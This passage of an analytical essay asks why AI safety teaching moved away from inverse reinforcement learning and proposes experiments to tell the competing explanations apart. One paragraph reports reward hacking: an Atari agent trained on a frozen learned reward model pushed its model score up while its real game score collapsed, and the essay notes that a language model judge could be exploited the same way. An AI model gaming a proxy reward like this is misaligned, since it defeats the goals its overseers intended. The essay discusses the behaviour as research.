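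Barnett's argument bears most directly on the claim in Shah's series that people can't write down an adequate model of human error. Suppose a designer tells a language model that a woman orders fruit the evening before, takes cake when the trolley arrives, and regrets it afterwards. Its reply will probably be that she would rather have had the fruit. Nobody had to program hyperbolic discounting into it or list the occasions when people give in to temptation. For everyday cases, the language model gives a better account of human mistakes than anything available when the essays were written, which makes what the 2022 course notes call "implausibly accurate models" of people seem less implausible.

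Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to language models trained on human text, because writing is also behaviour. A designer who treats the model's answers as a guide to someone's values adds an assumption that does not come from the text. The assumption is reasonable and may be the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann were looking for.

Language models only partly affect Christiano's argument, which concerns machines meant to do much better than people at tasks such as designing a city. A language model's answers can show what people consider a mistake in city planning, but they are much less useful where nearly everyone is wrong or nobody has yet thought about the question. They can help a machine avoid the mistakes people recognise, which is a real improvement on copying those mistakes.

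The definition of ambitious value learning sets an even harder test, because the function must remain a good guide when a very capable system maximises it. Agreement with people on ordinary cases doesn't show that the function would pass. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score from the model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. A language model's judgements could fail in the same way if a system searched hard enough for outcomes the model overrates.

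MIRI's reply is about whether developers could make a system adopt the right goal, a question that the opening part of Shah's series set aside. The reply is therefore compatible with Barnett's claim that human values have become easier to specify. If Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger are right, the difficulty of inferring values was never the main obstacle to safe AI, which would be another reason for introductory courses to drop the topic.

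### What would distinguish the explanations

If people moved away from IRL because of human error, those who developed the alternative should have said so at the time. Leike and colleagues gave it as one of two reasons, but Christiano and colleagues, who published six months before Armstrong and Mindermann posted their theorem, did not give it as a reason. An experiment could test directly whether human error holds IRL back. Researchers would collect demonstrations and comparisons from the same people, on the same task, for the same number of hours, and then give the IRL system an accurate account of the demonstrators' mistakes. If IRL then did as well as learning from comparisons, the taught explanation would be right that human error was the obstacle. The three experiments on human error did not include comparisons, so they supply only half of this test.

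If the obstacle to IRL was that people can't demonstrate what they want, IRL should have survived mainly where demonstrations are easy. Abbeel's helicopters and the backflipping robot fit this pattern, since expert pilots can fly a helicopter but nobody can show a robot how to move a body unlike their own. Language models fit it less well, because Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarising model on comparisons even though most people can write a short summary.

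Cost would explain the summarization case if comparing summaries produces better results than spending the same hours writing them. A direct trial with a fixed budget would test this. The 2017 experiments came close because they recorded hours and dollars, but they did not include an IRL system for comparison.

The claim that IRL was never set aside outside one community is the easiest to check. If it is true, the number of IRL papers in robotics, machine learning and cognitive science did not fall after 2018, while mentions in AI safety courses did. The courses did drop IRL, and university teaching, the 2024 work on inferring goals and the 2025 survey show that research and teaching continued elsewhere. But these few examples don't show whether the amount rose or fell. Finding out would require a yearly count of papers, with those that infer rewards from behaviour counted separately from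 those that use "inverse reinforcement learning" as a name for RLHF.
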